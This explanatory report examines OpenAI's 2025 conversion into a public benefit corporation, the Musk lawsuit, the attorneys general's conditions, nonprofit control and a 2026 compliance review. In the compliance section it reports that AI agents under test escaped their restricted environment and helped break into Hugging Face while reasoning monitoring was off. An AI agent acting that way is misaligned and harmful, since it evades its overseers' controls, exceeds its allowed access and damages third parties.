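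Normally a party can't appeal until the trial court has finished the whole case, and parts of this one are still open. On May 19, Musk's lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, under a rule that allows this when there is no good reason to wait. As of August 10, 2026, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. His company xAI has an appeal before the Ninth Circuit in a separate lawsuit over data center trade secrets.

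The open claims mostly concern competition. Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted rivals through exclusive licensing and computing deals, and by limiting the ability of OpenAI's investors to fund competitors. That last allegation could lead a judge to review some of OpenAI's terms with investors, though under antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* describes OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk as claims of harassment.

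In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to mediate the whole dispute. Both sides must send representatives with authority to settle. If they settle the charitable trust claim, the Ninth Circuit may never consider whether Musk sued in time, and no court will have to decide in his case whether OpenAI kept its promises to its donors.

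## What replaced the agreement after the 2025 restructuring

By the time Musk's case reached a jury, OpenAI had replaced the contract that contained the mission-first clause. On October 28, 2025, it turned its for-profit limited liability company into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. A corporation's main governing document is a certificate of incorporation, not an operating agreement. The certificate is filed with the state, and anyone can order a copy. According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, Delaware approved the 30-page certificate at 8:07 that morning.

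OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a separate charity with no control over the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control but still intended to drop the caps on returns. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's explanation that the caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

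| Under the operating agreement | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission takes precedence over profit | The mission takes precedence in safety and security decisions, and directors balance it against other interests elsewhere |
| No obligation to make a profit | Directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests but need not maximize profit |
| Capped returns, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Ordinary stock without caps; the nonprofit received 26 percent and a warrant for more |
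| The nonprofit manages the business through a company it owns | The nonprofit appoints the directors, who manage the business |
| The nonprofit's board determines when OpenAI has reached AGI | The nonprofit has no separate right to govern AGI |
| The Charter is part of the contract | The corporation must publish the Charter and use its principles |

### The duty to balance

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the business materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate, but it does not rank the three.

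Suppose OpenAI could spend $500 million on free access for schools in poor countries, with no prospect of earning the money back. Under the old notice, the general partner could have justified the spending by citing the mission and the fact that it had no obligation to make a profit. The new directors must also consider what the stockholders would lose.

The directors could probably still approve the spending. A judge will accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. But the same standard would protect a board that rejected the program because it cost too much, whereas the old clause stated which interest came first.

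Not For Private Gain raised this problem in May 2025. Directors appointed by the nonprofit would owe the same duty to balance as directors chosen by investors, so even if the nonprofit replaced the whole board, the new directors might feel bound to make the same choice. The campaign asked the attorneys general to have the old priority written into the certificate. The attorneys general obtained it only for safety and security decisions.

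### Who can sue over the balance

Section 367 limits lawsuits over the balancing duty to stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the corporation's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2 percent stake was worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own far more than that, but hardly any employee could qualify alone.

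A stock market listing would therefore let many more people sue. Most of them would have bought shares to make money, and their most likely complaint would be that the directors had given profit too little weight. Investors in OpenAI LP would have had difficulty making that complaint after accepting the notice. Members of the public gain nothing from the change, because under section 365 directors owe no duty to people merely because they benefit from the corporation's stated purpose.

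Not For Private Gain stated in 2025 that no reported case had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission since Delaware passed the law more than a decade earlier. It is unclear whether the 2 percent threshold applies to OpenAI's special rule on safety. That rule replaces balancing, so an employee with a few shares might argue that she was enforcing the certificate rather than section 365.

### Where the mission still overrides profit

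The special rule comes from conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded his conditions in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, dated October 27. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the statement's main terms.

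Both attorneys general required OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The rule is stricter on these issues than the old clause, which ranked the mission above profit but let the general partner consider both.

In the earlier example, a model could earn $2 billion a year and might help criminals attack hospitals. A director could not vote to release it on the grounds that stockholders would benefit. But she could argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, which serves the mission, so a financial motive could still influence her vote.

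Neither attorney general listed the decisions that count as safety and security. California's text includes everything that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee do or decide in that role, so the committee can probably bring a borderline matter under the rule by taking it up. The rule clearly covers the release of a model with hacking skills and almost certainly doesn't cover the price of a ChatGPT subscription. It is less clear whether it covers lobbying against an AI safety bill. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying.

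The committee can also require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI Group had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on OpenAI Group's, though he can attend its meetings as an observer.

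OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The public knows that an important power exists but not exactly how far it extends, as with section 6.4 of the operating agreement.

### How the nonprofit controls the new board

The nonprofit controls OpenAI Group through a class of stock called Class N. As long as the nonprofit holds this stock, only it can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI Group also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or its material assets, or create most kinds of new stock with the right to vote on directors.

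This control does not depend on the 26 percent stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. Only the nonprofit's own board can give up the Class N stock.

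The nonprofit shares the power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, stockholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If all the ordinary shares voted together in the proportions OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft would have about 27 percent of the vote and the other investors 47 percent, so those investors would need the support of Microsoft or the nonprofit to reach two-thirds. The nonprofit would also appoint the replacement, which makes the stockholders' power more useful for threatening directors than for taking over the board.

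Appointing directors still gives the nonprofit less control than it had before the restructuring, when it could tell the business's manager what to do. The new directors manage the corporation under their own legal duties, and if they make a bad commercial decision, the nonprofit's main remedy is to dismiss them.

In practice, the two boards have nearly the same members. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance", and it does make a standoff between the boards unlikely. But it also means most of the nonprofit's directors would have to judge their own work at the corporation. The California memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, to ensure that those duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". That description fits their duties on the nonprofit's board, but when they make an ordinary business decision for the corporation,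 section 365 requires them to weigh stockholders' interests as well.

### What the attorneys general learn and when

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission
- a charter amendment that takes away the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N stock
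- moving either headquarters out of California

The notice must include all the material facts, or it does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, but cannot veto it. To stop it, he would have to go to court or persuade OpenAI to drop it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Delaware's terms include a similar notice period but not the rule on moving headquarters.

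OpenAI also agreed to regular meetings, with members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee available twice a year and senior executives of OpenAI Group available every quarter. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware law alone requires only a statement to stockholders every two years.

California's attorney general is a party to the memorandum, though he did not sign the operating agreement. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes under it go to the San Francisco Superior Court. It solves part of the old enforcement problem because a public official now holds specific written promises from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain argues that state oversight is legally narrower than before, because the nonprofit controls less of the business, but may be more active in practice.

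### What the nonprofit received in place of the caps

The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit owned about 2 percent and had the right to everything above the investors' caps. The 2 percent figure comes from Not For Private Gain, which relies on 2023 reporting.

Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns and on the size of the old caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Suppose the caps for investors and employees totaled $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received 2 percent until they were reached.

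| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, before any warrant |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit is much better off if OpenAI becomes a very large but conventional company, and much worse off if AGI makes it the most profitable business in history. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi estimates the nonprofit's loss at hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an estimate depends heavily on how likely one thinks the extreme outcome is.

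The warrant restores some of what the nonprofit gave up. If OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the nonprofit will receive additional shares, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the nonprofit for favoring speed over caution. Its description of the warrant suggests that the nonprofit would receive the shares if the price reached the target at any time within the 15 years. OpenAI's explanation refers to the price when the warrant expires, which would weaken the incentive to hurry but not the incentive to grow the company.

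Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value, and they warn that a court or regulator could order OpenAI to transfer more equity. Delaware did hire the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, and OpenAI says independent financial advisers counseled the nonprofit's board. But neither has released a valuation, and California's attorney general expressly relied on information from OpenAI when he accepted the terms as fair or reasonable.

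### The dispute over what survived

OpenAI says that the nonprofit still controls the business and that both have the same mission. It calls the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The claim about control is true if control means choosing the directors.

Critics of the new structure mostly object that the same mission now has less legal force. Not For Private Gain described the final deal as a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission". It said that profit used to be subordinate to the mission in every decision and is now subordinate only in decisions about safety and security.

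The attorneys general kept the Charter as OpenAI Group's statement of principles, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI and help it instead. But OpenAI did not put that promise in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have bound the corporation. Under the old agreement, investors had at least accepted that the Charter's principles came before profit. OpenAI could still argue that standing aside for a safer rival is a safety decision, in which case its directors could not consider the cost to stockholders.

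The nonprofit has largely lost its special role in AGI. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's earlier description of the structure, in which AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The nonprofit can now influence AGI only through its safety powers and its choice of directors. The campaign suggests a stronger right might have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. The Safety and Security Committee could still block the release of an AGI system it considered dangerous, but it has no announced power to withhold a safe one so that the public would benefit rather than investors.

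Other critics have focused on the wording of the mission. In the old notice, the goal was for "safe" AGI to be developed and benefit humanity, but OpenAI now usually omits "safe" when it states the mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School, told Fortune (2026) that such changes signal that OpenAI puts profit above safety. The binding rule on safety decisions is some evidence against his view, although OpenAI had to accept it for the restructuring to go ahead. The Fortune article also says the nonprofit ceded "74% control", which confuses its share of the stock with its power over the board.

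### The September 2026 compliance assessment

Nearly a year after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's conduct against 20 of the commitments. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated one commitment, on risks to teenagers, as partly met and another as uncertain. Two were not yet due, and it called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the remaining three.

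| Commitment rated potentially noncompliant | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | OpenAI's handling of the agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI Group gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight, and no chief executive |
| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | Commercial ties between a majority of directors and OpenAI or its market |

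The evidence on the first commitment concerns a cyberattack in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on the agents.

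This is strong evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence of a breach. The rule concerns what directors may consider, and nobody has shown that the directors knew of these choices or put stockholders first. Employees could have made the same mistakes out of haste or overconfidence. Not For Private Gain acknowledges uncertainty about the role the Safety and Security Committee played.

The campaign also criticized OpenAI for failing to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not changed it since April 2025. It was also supposed to add rules for models with critical capabilities before building one, but it rated Astra critical for hacking before adding them. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework and had paused some of its work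 on Astra. The memorandum doesn't require annual updates to the framework, so this lapse doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, though it does bear on how seriously OpenAI takes safety.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee therefore used its power, though the public doesn't know which models it delayed or for how long.

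Its ability to supervise a company of OpenAI's size is more doubtful, because its members are part-time directors. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, but he did not mention the nonprofit's power to stop a release.

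The board is independent in the narrow sense that Altman is the only director who works for the company. Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties for six of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Altman. David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both companies are OpenAI customers. The memorandum lets OpenAI Group's board decide whether such a tie could compromise a director's judgment.

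### The second independent seat

OpenAI also had until late October 2026 to add a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Soon after the assessment, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he would attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

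His appointment seems to meet Delaware's condition, which requires only two directors who do not sit on the corporation's board. California's text instead refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. Read strictly, this means someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. A regulator might not insist on that reading, since an outsider is arguably more independent than a director who has just left the corporation's board.

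OpenAI's website left the matter unclear. In early November 2026, after the deadline, its structure page listed Christiano as a director but still named Kolter as the only director not on both boards. It also still described the second director's move as upcoming. The page probably combined a new list of names with older text.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI has given outsiders little to verify for most of the 20 commitments.

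### What OpenAI tells investors now

In March 2026, CNBC reported on a document that OpenAI had given to prospective investors in its latest funding round. The document resembled a stock market prospectus, with a long section on risks. OpenAI warned that it depended on Microsoft for much of its money and computing power, that a conflict over Taiwan could interrupt its supply of chips, and that it had about $665 billion in estimated computing commitments through 2030. It also listed lawsuits, including at least 14 brought by ChatGPT users or their families over deaths and other injuries.

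OpenAI listed its structure as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent among these risks. In the 2019 paperwork, the mission came first. CNBC's account does not mention any advice to think of the investment as a donation, or any statement that OpenAI has no obligation to make a profit. The report may have left these out, but a reporter who saw the donation advice in a document for a $110 billion funding round would probably have mentioned it.

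Most of the 2026 list covers things that could go wrong while OpenAI tries to make money, whereas the old notice covered the risk that OpenAI might choose not to try. OpenAI could still make a similar choice when safety is at stake, so investors in OpenAI Group have reason to want a clear explanation of the rule on safety decisions.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the new list's disclosure about Microsoft was a standard legal risk factor and had nothing to do with a prospectus.

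OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), the company was not close to making a profit and would reportedly spend more than $100 billion in cash by 2029. The old warning that it might never make a profit would still be reasonable, if only as an ordinary business risk.

The prospectus was not public by early November, so outsiders could not compare its treatment of mission and profit with the notice's. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause or put conditions on the offering until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. They also report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

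Companies that list in the United States must normally publish their charter and important contracts with the prospectus. A listing could therefore reveal how the Safety and Security Committee's approval right works. Investors may have to wait, because OpenAI postponed its plans to go public. UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* reports that Brockman said on November 4 that the company would likely be ready the following year.
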